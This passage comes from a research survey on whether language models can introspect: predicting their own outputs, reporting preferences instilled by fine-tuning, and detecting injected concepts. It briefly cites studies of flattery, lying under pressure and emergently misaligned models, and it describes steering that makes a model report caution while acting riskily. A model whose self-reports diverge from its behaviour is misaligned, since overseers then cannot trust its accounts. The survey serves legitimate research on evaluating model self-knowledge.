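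Song and colleagues found no evidence that a model's answers drew on special knowledge of its own probabilities. On the 294 sentence pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models had understood the grammar questions, since all of them picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance. Some of the models were copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random values they started training from, and a copy's answers matched another copy's probabilities about as well as its own. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. They found the same in a second experiment, where models chose between two words to continue a passage from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense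 or a random string of words.

An invented example shows how similarity could produce the advantage in *Looking Inward*. Suppose model B gives the same answer as model A on 40% of prompts and predicts A's answers with 34% accuracy, while model C agrees with A on 70% of prompts and predicts its answers with 45% accuracy. If accuracy rises in a straight line with agreement, a model that always agreed with A should reach about 56%. Similarity would then explain A's whole advantage if A predicts itself with 56% accuracy, but would leave 9 points unexplained if A reaches 65%. The straight line is a guess, so an outsider nearly identical to A would make a better comparison than two that are quite different from it.

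The grammar experiments are weaker evidence against *Looking Inward* than they might seem. The models tested were not trained to predict themselves, which the earlier models had needed. The prompts were also questions about English, not about the model. People can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without considering how likely they are to say it, and a model could do the same. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might still show introspection.

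Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are at modelling them, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. But he doesn't think these results show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. This reading of both studies seems right to me, because the similarity objection explains the advantage without removing it. An exact copy of A would predict A just as well as A does, so comparing scores can't show whether A's advantage comes from examining itself or just from being the same network as the one it predicts.

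### How cheaply could an outsider do it?

A stricter test requires a model to have an advantage over any outside method that uses no more computation. Song and colleagues developed this criterion in their dispute with Comșa and Shanahan about sampling temperature. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than outsiders did, and neither did better than chance.

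Comșa and Shanahan aimed to show what kind of report could count as introspection, and did not measure accuracy. They also pointed out that a developer could give one model's conversation to a second model, which would continue as if it had written the earlier turns. Song and colleagues do not count such reports as introspection, because the second model can draw the same conclusion from the same text.

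The two definitions also classify a model's judgments of its own confidence differently. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could answer a question several times and judge its confidence by how far the answers agree. If nine of ten answers name the same year, the model can conclude that it is fairly sure of the date. This qualifies as introspection under their definition, since the model's internal state causes the agreement. It fails the stricter criterion because anyone with access to the model could sample ten answers and reach the same conclusion with the same amount of computation.

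Song and colleagues count computations, not their price, so an outsider with slower hardware is not at a disadvantage. They also allow very low-level facts to be excluded. A network with a shortcut for reading the value of one of its neurons would do this better than any outsider, but few people would call it introspection.

Read literally, the criterion also excludes most of the results in *Looking Inward*. An outsider can find the second letter of A's next animal by running A on the original prompt. That takes a few tokens and is nearly always right, while the models' self-predictions were right about half the time. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use. Yet Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence of privileged access, so they may not intend to let the outsider run A.

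*In-Context Neurofeedback* defines privileged access in a way that excludes outsiders who can run the model. The model must be able to get at a fact through its internal states, while an outsider who sees only its input and output text cannot reliably recover that fact. Whether a model has privileged access can therefore depend on whether the outsider is allowed to run it. This matters less when running the model takes a lot of computation, for example when the question is what it will conclude after thousands of words of reasoning.

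### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues included predictions of this kind in Introspect-Bench, a benchmark of 796 items published in March 2026. They divide a model's knowledge of its own policy into three parts. Short-term introspection means predicting a property of the next few words, such as what the third word will be. Long-term introspection means predicting something that emerges only over a long output, such as the model's choice in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Inverse introspection means finding the input that would make the model most likely to produce a given text. In one inverse task, the model sees a text it wrote and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

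The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. They collected three sets of probabilities from each model: its choice after written reasoning (p), its forecast of that choice without reasoning (p′), and its immediate choice (p*). The immediate choice is a useful baseline because an outsider can get it from the model with no more computation than the forecast takes.

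To compare them, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model chooses to report a colleague with a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. Its forecast was 0.7 and its immediate choice 0.5. The divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03

for the forecast and about 0.19 for the immediate choice, so the forecast was much closer. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 showed a large difference in this direction. Its forecasts were, on average, much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

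This kind of self-prediction is more useful than naming a letter, but it may not depend on self-knowledge. Asking GPT 5.2 what it would conclude after careful reasoning could simply lead it to consider the dilemma more carefully. A tester could check this by asking it what a different model would conclude after reasoning. If it gave the same forecast, it would be predicting which conclusion the arguments support, not what it in particular would conclude.

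Without any fine-tuning, models were on average better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them across the whole benchmark (p = 0.021). But the comparison used the average of the other models, which is easier to beat than the best of them. For example, if model A scores 55% on predicting itself and three other models score 40%, 45% and 62% on predicting A, then A beats their average of 49% even though one of them predicts A more accurately than A does.

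Larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7% over the four tasks, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 55.8%. GPT-4o scored 66.3% and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 61.5%, but GPT-4.1 Mini came close to GPT-4o with 65.0%. Models that were good at one task were often not good at the others. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average, 66.9%, mainly because it was good at identifying prompts. All the models scored above 90% on the clue game, so it hardly distinguished them.

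Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the open model Qwen3-32B. They compared its computation when it made an immediate choice in a dilemma with its computation when it forecast the choice it would make after reasoning. The two diverged at layer 60, where attention from the last token was spread more widely over the text in the forecast. Putting the forecast's attention pattern into the immediate-choice run accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the output. The researchers call the spreading "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it lets the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as written reasoning would.

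The evidence that this is a mechanism of introspection is weak. The prompt that asks for a forecast is longer, so attention has more tokens to spread over regardless of what the model is doing. More than three-quarters of the shift remains unexplained. Reading a dilemma more broadly is also a way of thinking about the dilemma, and it would help just as much in predicting any other careful reasoner.

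### Controls

Evidence from other tasks shows how much the choice of outsider matters. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. Qwen knew more of the correct answers, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama's answers hidden. They still found little sign that models had special knowledge of their own correctness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw a record of their past behaviour and predicted how they would behave on other questions. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28.

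Studies that compare explanations, whether or not the models had special training, also have conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found one.

A tester who finds that A predicts itself better than B does should therefore run these checks:

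- Compare each property with its own majority guess, and run A more than once on each prompt. If A's answer varies between runs, even a perfect predictor will score below 100%.
- Swap the roles of A and B, and add an outsider that is clearly more capable than A.
- Give the outsider the same examples as A and any record of past behaviour that A can see, and tell it that it is predicting another model.
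- Include an outsider that is nearly identical to A, such as a version trained from a different random start.
- Score the prompts on which A and the outsider behave differently as a separate group. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage on factual questions only when they did this.
- Train A to predict both itself and B by name. If A is only answering the underlying question, its predictions of B on new prompts will look like its own answers.
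- Include behaviour that emerges only in long answers, and compare A's forecasts with what an outsider could learn for the same amount of computation, including by running A.

If A passes all of these, it has information about its own behaviour that the outsiders could not get as easily. That would help someone who wants a forecast but can't afford to run the model. Passing would not show how A gets the information or that A uses it when it writes. Finding out how A gets it takes experiments on the activations, such as injecting a concept and asking the model what it detects. A failure is harder to interpret, because the models in *Looking Inward* did little better than guessing the most common answer until they were trained to predict their own behaviour.

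A model that predicts its own behaviour very well may not be able to explain it. The teacher's assistant might correctly predict a mark of 14 and still give the wrong reason for it.

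## Testing whether a model can report preferences it learned from examples

To score a model's account of what drives its choices, a tester has to know what drives them. Researchers can make sure they know by instilling a preference themselves. They fine-tune a model on examples of choices that all follow one rule, without stating the rule, and then ask the model about it in a new conversation. That conversation contains no earlier choices from which the model could infer the rule.

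For instance, developers could train the marking assistant on 500 pairs of essays in which the shorter essay is always the right answer. They would keep words like "short" and "concise" out of the data, then ask the assistant what it values in an essay. They would also train a second copy on the same pairs, with the longer essay as the right answer. If both copies answer "concision", they are probably repeating a common opinion about good writing. If the first answers "concision" and the second answers "detail", the training caused the difference.

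### Attitudes to risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied this design to attitudes to risk. They had GPT-4o write 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take $50 for certain or a 50% probability of $100, without using words like "risk" and "chance". They trained one copy of GPT-4o to always pick the riskier option on these questions, and another to always pick the safer one.

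When the researchers asked each copy to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the first answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time, and the second always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without this training most often answered "balanced" or "cautious". The difference also appeared when the researchers told the models that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked what photosynthesis is. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

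Most of these questions mention risk, which identifies the trait to describe. Broader questions are harder to answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted many kinds of behaviour in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and asked questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Models of every size described the implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time when they hadn't been trained to give such reports. The comparison with Betley's results is loose because the models and behaviours differ, but a tester should include some questions that don't name the trait.

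The training also changed how the models described other people. When Betley and colleagues asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking copy tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than it described itself. They then added questions about six other people to the training data, with the answers GPT-4o would normally give. This almost eliminated the effect, even for people who were not in the data, and barely weakened the model's description of itself as risk-seeking.

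In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to play a game in which one player steers a conversation until the other says a secret word. In some models, the Assistant's word was "bark" and the word of a character called Quanta-Lingua was "ring", while in others the words were swapped. When asked whether the Assistant or Quanta-Lingua was more likely to steer towards a given word, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.82.

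So the models could distinguish two policies, but they described Quanta-Lingua's about as well as their own. One test suggested that they learned about Quanta-Lingua more easily. In it, the researchers replaced one of the two options with a misleading name, such as "RingBot" when the word was "ring". The models still gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40 when it was the right answer, but gave "you" only 0.18 when that was right. Betley and colleagues suggest that models already have ideas about themselves that interfere with this learning.

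### One push towards a concept

A model may need only a simple mechanism to report its attitude to risk correctly. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The adapter added nearly the same pattern to the model's activations whatever the text was, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding a single fixed pattern without any adapter was enough to make the model correctly describe itself as risky or safe.

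Wang and colleagues suggest that the network already has a representation of risk that it uses for many purposes, and that training pushes its activations towards that representation. This push makes the model more likely both to choose risky options and to answer "risky" when asked about its character. The model can therefore describe itself correctly without examining its choices. The push would also explain the result for Lucy, because it affects every question that involves risk, whoever the question is about.

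In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a single pattern also worked for a model trained to write insecure code. The patterns for code and for risk were almost unrelated, and adding one rarely produced the self-description associated with the other. This counts against a general mechanism for self-description.

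When a model hasn't been trained on risky choices, altering its internal activity may change the choices it makes without changing how it describes itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models. The researchers derived some patterns of internal activity from the models' own decisions in two gambling tasks, and others from written descriptions of risk-takers. They then added each pattern while the models played the tasks or filled in personality questionnaires. The patterns from decisions changed how the models played in every case but had little effect on the questionnaires, while the patterns from descriptions usually changed the questionnaire answers and never clearly changed the play. Combining the two kinds could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took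 more risks.

A model that can report a preference it learned from examples may still be unable to report the ones it already had. *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, covering things like flattery and lying under pressure. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between the two was 0.04. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16.

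### Preferences nobody could guess

A model needs only one small hint to choose correctly between familiar descriptions such as "bold" and "cautious". In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instilled preferences that are much harder to guess. They invented 100 shoppers with names from fiction and myth, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and a model could not use common sense to guess which he preferred.

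The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, or 5,000 in total. The training data never included the weights. To find out what each model had learned, they had it make 50 new choices per shopper and fitted a logistic regression to those choices, which finds the weights that best predict them. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

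They then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged ten reports per shopper. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The same models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so background knowledge explains almost none of the correlation. A correlation of 0.54 is modest, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

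Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

The training on reports also improved the models' reports for 100 new shoppers whose choices they had never seen. The models had to rely on their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Unlike the earlier weights, these were not random, which makes the result weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Common sense about cereal could guide both the choices and the reports, and the training might have taught the models to express common sense as numbers. A tester could check this by having a different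 model, trained on the same reports, guess the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to give accurate reports without introspection.

### How to score a choice and a report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, moved this experiment to open models, so that they could examine the computation behind the choices and the reports. They gave each option x a score

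U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the character's weight on attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. The character picks the option with the higher score.

Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine. He gives noise, which ranges from 40 to 80 decibels, a weight of −100, and price, which ranges from £300 to £700, a weight of −50. Machine A makes 50 decibels and costs £600. Machine B makes 70 decibels and costs £400. The machines are otherwise identical.

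| | Noise on a 0–1 scale | Price on a 0–1 scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.25 | 0.75 | −25 − 37.5 = −62.5 |
| Machine B | 0.75 | 0.25 | −75 − 12.5 = −87.5 |

Gregor picks A. If the two weights were swapped, he would pick B, so each choice reveals something about the weights.

The researchers compared three sets of weights for each character: the intended weights p, the weights p̂ that best explain the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reports. They defined

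decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

A model that learned the wrong weights and accurately reported them would get a perfect faithfulness score, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model learned the intended preference.

With two attributes, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so suppose Gregor also cares about capacity, warranty length and spin speed. The model's choices imply weights of −100 for noise, −50 for price, and 90, 40 and 20 for the other three. It reports −60, −70, 50, 60 and 20, in the same order. Its faithfulness is high, at 0.91, but the reported weights weight price more heavily than noise and give machine A a lower score than machine B, so they imply the wrong choice. A high average correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a report explains a particular decision. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a model that reported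 half of each weight its choices imply would still score 1.

### Accurate reports can come late in training

Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 characters, but not on reports. In their main run, which used the 32-billion-parameter model, choices and reports improved at different times.

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
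| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000 of training, the model mostly chose as the characters would but described their preferences poorly. Over the next 2,000 steps, its choices improved slightly and its reports became accurate, although no training example rewarded an accurate report. A tester who stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't describe what it had learned.

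This run is not typical, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness at step 2,000. The delay also depends on how the model answers. When the researchers let snapshots from the run reason in writing before answering, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. A model that reasons in writing could work through sample choices and infer the weights from them.

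Model size affected the reports much more than the choices. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, every model except the smallest gave somewhat faithful reports, probably because the same common sense guided its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences eliminated this agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it.

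The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative faithfulness scores. If such a model's choices favoured quiet washing machines, it tended to report a preference for noisy ones. Reports unrelated to the choices would score near zero, so something in these models linked the two in reverse. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

They also trained two sizes of Gemma 4, using 15 combinations of settings in all. Only the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, had runs that reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In the other runs where the model chose well, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. Gemma's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so this kind of training doesn't always make reports improve later than choices.

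### Storing preferences in earlier layers

To find where the preferences were stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the network's 64 layers and noted the layer at which the choices and reports changed. The change came five to six layers earlier in the snapshot from step 3,000 than in the one from step 1,000, so the preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers during training. The faithful Gemma model also stored its preferences in early layers.

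The researchers hypothesize that a network already has parts that can put a preference into words, but that these parts can use only information that reaches them before they finish. If they finish by layer 45, a preference that enters the computation at layer 49 can still affect whether the model answers "A" or "B", but it comes too late to influence a report. A preference that enters at layer 38 can influence both the choice and the report.

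The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which has 40 layers and had failed to give faithful reports when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, the model learned to choose well and its reports were much more faithful than before. Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which could have explained the improvement, so they also tried freezing the early layers and training the late ones. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative, so the improvement came from which layers were trained, not how many.

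This is good evidence that early storage helps a model report what it has learned. It doesn't explain why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the 32-billion-parameter model without intervention. The results with frozen layers also suggest a possible reason for the negative scores, though the researchers call it speculative. Late layers may learn a version of the preferences that produces the right choices but makes the reports inaccurate, and the smaller models may contain only that version.

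### Comparing the parts behind choices and reports

If a choice and a report draw on the same stored preference, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues measured this overlap without taking into account whether the reports were true. They trained a small extra adapter on top of each of the snapshots from steps 1,000 and 3,000, using the choices of one new character. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the later snapshot gave faithful reports.

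For each model, they used a method called attribution patching. They gradually turned the small adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's choices. They did the same for the numbers in its reports. The model's attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if three parts contribute 3, 4 and 0 to the choices and 4, 3 and 0 to the reports, the similarity is 0.96. If only the third part contributes to the reports, the similarity is 0.

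The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the adapter contributed most to both choices and reports at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, it contributed most to reports at layer 38 but to choices at layer 49, which fits the hypothesis about timing.

Attribution scores only estimate the effect of changing the network, so the researchers also changed it directly. They switched on only the parts of the small adapter that mattered most for choices and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reports this recovered, then did the reverse. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

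A tester can't yet use this method to decide whether to believe a particular model. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the faithful models and 0.10 among the unfaithful ones, so the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.2 would reject about 30% of the faithful models and accept about 12% of the unfaithful ones.

All the faithful models are also built on the later snapshot, and the additional 2,000 steps of training might have raised attribution similarity for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing characters within the step-1,000 snapshot, where the model reported the preferences of some of its 100 characters much better than those of others. Attribution similarity was higher for the characters whose preferences it reported well, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence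 interval that barely excluded zero.

### Why shared parts matter for grounding

A faithful report matches the model's choices, but to be grounded it must also be caused by what it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an experiment can change a model's behaviour and its report by separate routes, which they call causal bypassing. Training on Gregor's purchases might store a tendency to choose quiet machines in one place and a tendency to describe Gregor as someone who likes quiet in another. The report would be accurate, but it would stay the same if a researcher deleted the first tendency.

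The experiments of Betley and of Plunkett measured only the models' outputs, so they can't rule out that a model uses separate mechanisms for its choices and its reports. Attribution similarity can help, since such a model should rely on different parts for each. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with faithful reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through a mechanism unconnected to its choices.

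Even high similarity shows only that a choice and a report have a common cause. That is enough to ground a report about Gregor's preference, because the stored preference is what the report describes and it helps to produce the report. A report about how the model reached a particular decision would also have to depend on that decision.

The comparison also covers the whole adapter, much of which could be needed for any question about Gregor, for example to recognise his name. A more specific test would alter only the stored preference about noise. If Gregor's choices then stopped depending on noise, the reported weight on noise should fall to about zero and the other four reported weights should stay the same.

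### Gregor Samsa is not the model

The characters in these experiments are fictitious. A model that learns Gregor's taste in washing machines and reports it correctly has learned something about Gregor. Shiller's Spider-Man argument in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* therefore applies to Gregor. It also applies to the Assistant, so replacing "Gregor" with "you" would not remove the objection.

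Betley's risk experiment asked models about "you", as did Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models behave harmfully in general, then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than they did before it or after the second. But training could produce these ratings by making harmful language more likely in general, much as training on risky choices makes the word "bold" more likely. A tester could check this by asking the same models to rate a friend or another assistant.

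Training can also make a model worse at reporting the behaviour it has learned. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but that it would avoid. Before this training, the model named 0.48 of the five on average. It named 0.16 after training on example recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

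The model may have lost the ability to mention the ingredients at all. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes before training, 36% after training on examples and 14% after reinforcement learning. The reward had penalised the words themselves, so the model avoided them even when talking about someone else. A tester can avoid this problem by training on choices that don't suppress the words the report needs, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their "A" or "B" answers.

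### A stored trait is not a current decision

In the experiments with fictitious shoppers, the experimenters ask for a report by showing the model two options and asking how heavily it weighted each attribute in its decision. But the model has made no decision in that conversation. It can answer from information about the character stored during training, just as a person who knows they are impatient can say so without noticing any impatience at that moment. Morris and Plunkett warn that such knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a fact about the model for every situation it might meet.

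To test whether a model is observing how it made a decision or relying on a stored preference, researchers would have to make a single decision that doesn't follow that preference. They could have the model choose a washing machine for Gregor while they block the noise figures from influencing the choice, and confirm on many pairs of machines that noise no longer makes a difference. They would then remove the block and ask the model, in the same conversation, how heavily it had weighted noise. A model that relies on Gregor's stored preference would still report about −100, while one that can observe how it made that decision should report a weight close to zero.

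## Testing reports about what is happening inside the model now

To check a model's report about its current state, a tester has to know what that state is. Concept injection makes this possible, because the tester chooses which concept's activation pattern to add. Lindsey used it to change whether Claude accepted an inserted word as its own, and to test whether Claude could report the added pattern. The conversation's text is the same with and without the pattern, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

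### How to inject a concept

Suppose a tester wants to inject the concept "bread".

1. The tester takes the activations at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words, which removes what all such requests have in common. If three of the activations are 2, 5 and 1 for bread and average 2, 1 and 3 for the other words, the concept vector is 0, 4 and −2.
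2. The tester chooses a layer and a strength. At a strength of 2, the tester adds 0, 8 and −4 to the activations at that layer. A weak injection may do nothing and a strong one makes the model write nonsense, so the tester tries many combinations.
3. The tester tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
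4. The tester asks the same question without an injection.
5. The tester scores detection (whether the model says yes) separately from identification (whether it names bread). The model has to say yes before it mentions bread. Otherwise it could notice that it had started writing about bread for no reason, and infer the injection from that.

The tester can choose the best combination of layer and strength with one set of words, then measure the success rate with another set to avoid exaggerating it.

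### Claude notices some injections

Lindsey ran this test on a range of Claude models with 50 random words. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The false-positive rate must therefore be low, though a rate of 3% could still produce no false positives in 100 trials.

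Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without detecting the injection, or detected the injection only after mentioning the concept.

In one trial, Lindsey made the vector from a prompt in capital letters. Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense". Lindsey couldn't check details like this with this experiment, and warns that the model may have made them up.

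Lindsey tested some simpler explanations:

- Injection might make Claude say yes to anything. But it did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no.
- Claude might claim to detect a thought because that gives it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.
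- Any disturbance might have the same effect. But Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at about four times the usual strength.

Claude models could also copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept that Lindsey had injected into their processing of it, so they weren't simply confusing the concept with the text.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 had recognised an injection. In the full prompt, Lindsey told the model what to look for, which ordinary users don't do.

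Post-training also affected the results. Base models often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and none named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Some did better than the released versions, while others raised many false alarms.

### Hits, false alarms and matched questions

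A model that always says yes detects every injection. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, corrects for this by comparing hits with false alarms. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses the standard measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of yes answers with an injection and F is the share without one. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A model with 60% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of 0.25. A model with 20% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.5, so it is much better at telling the trials apart although it has only a third as many hits.

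A high d′ can still mislead, because the injection may make the model more likely to say yes to any question of this kind. Suppose a tester asks three questions, each 100 times with "bread" injected and 100 times without.

| Question | Yes, nothing injected | Yes, "bread" injected |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 1 | 40 |
| Do you detect an injected thought in another model? | 1 | 35 |
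| Is the Earth flat? | 0 | 0 |

The d′ is 2.1 for the first question and 1.9 for the second. The model has no access to the other model, so whatever produces its yes answers to the second question could also produce nearly all its yes answers to the first. The remaining difference is 5 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. A tester who used only the question about the Earth would have missed this bias.

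*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on experiments with 14 open models, explains why easy questions can hide a general push toward "yes". The probability of "yes" depends on the gap between the model's scores (logits) for "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" scores 10 points below "no" on an easy question about the Earth and 3 points below it on the question about injected thoughts. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.005% and 4.7%. If an injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 points on both questions, the probabilities rise to 0.09% and 50%, and the tester notices only the second change.

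On average across those 14 models, injection pushed answers towards "yes" about as much on factual questions as on the question about injected thoughts. But individual models varied widely. Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B moved much more on the question about injected thoughts than on the factual questions, and Qwen-32B and OLMo-7B moved much less. The post suggests that injection makes models less certain, which moves a firm "no" towards the middle. If so, a firm "yes" should move towards "no". This happened in several models, but others moved the opposite way.

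In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, closely matched questions about themselves and about another model. With injections at many layers, the models answered yes equally often to both. At other layers they answered yes more often about themselves, but some bias toward answering yes remained. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it detected the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate at that layer, averaged over all injection strengths, was 54%. Bias therefore explains some of the detections at such layers, but not all of them.

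A tester can avoid the problem by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes", such as which of ten sentences a concept was injected into. Some models do far better than chance at this, but only when the injection is in an early layer.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. When asked whether their computation had changed, the models did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance). A model fine-tuned for this task got all 200 of its trials right, so the test could detect the skill.

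The information was also present in the models that failed. In two of them, a simple classifier reading the activations could distinguish altered runs from normal ones with 96% and 75% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a real alteration. Ferrara generalises to current open models, which goes too far for a study of such small ones.

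Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a signal in the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that sampled answers would have hidden. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The model could answer correctly only by using traces of the injection in the stored activations from the first exchange. Sampled answers would nearly always have been "no", so the researchers measured the probability the model gave to "yes".

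With a short, accurate explanation of the experiment, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one, and balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 70%.

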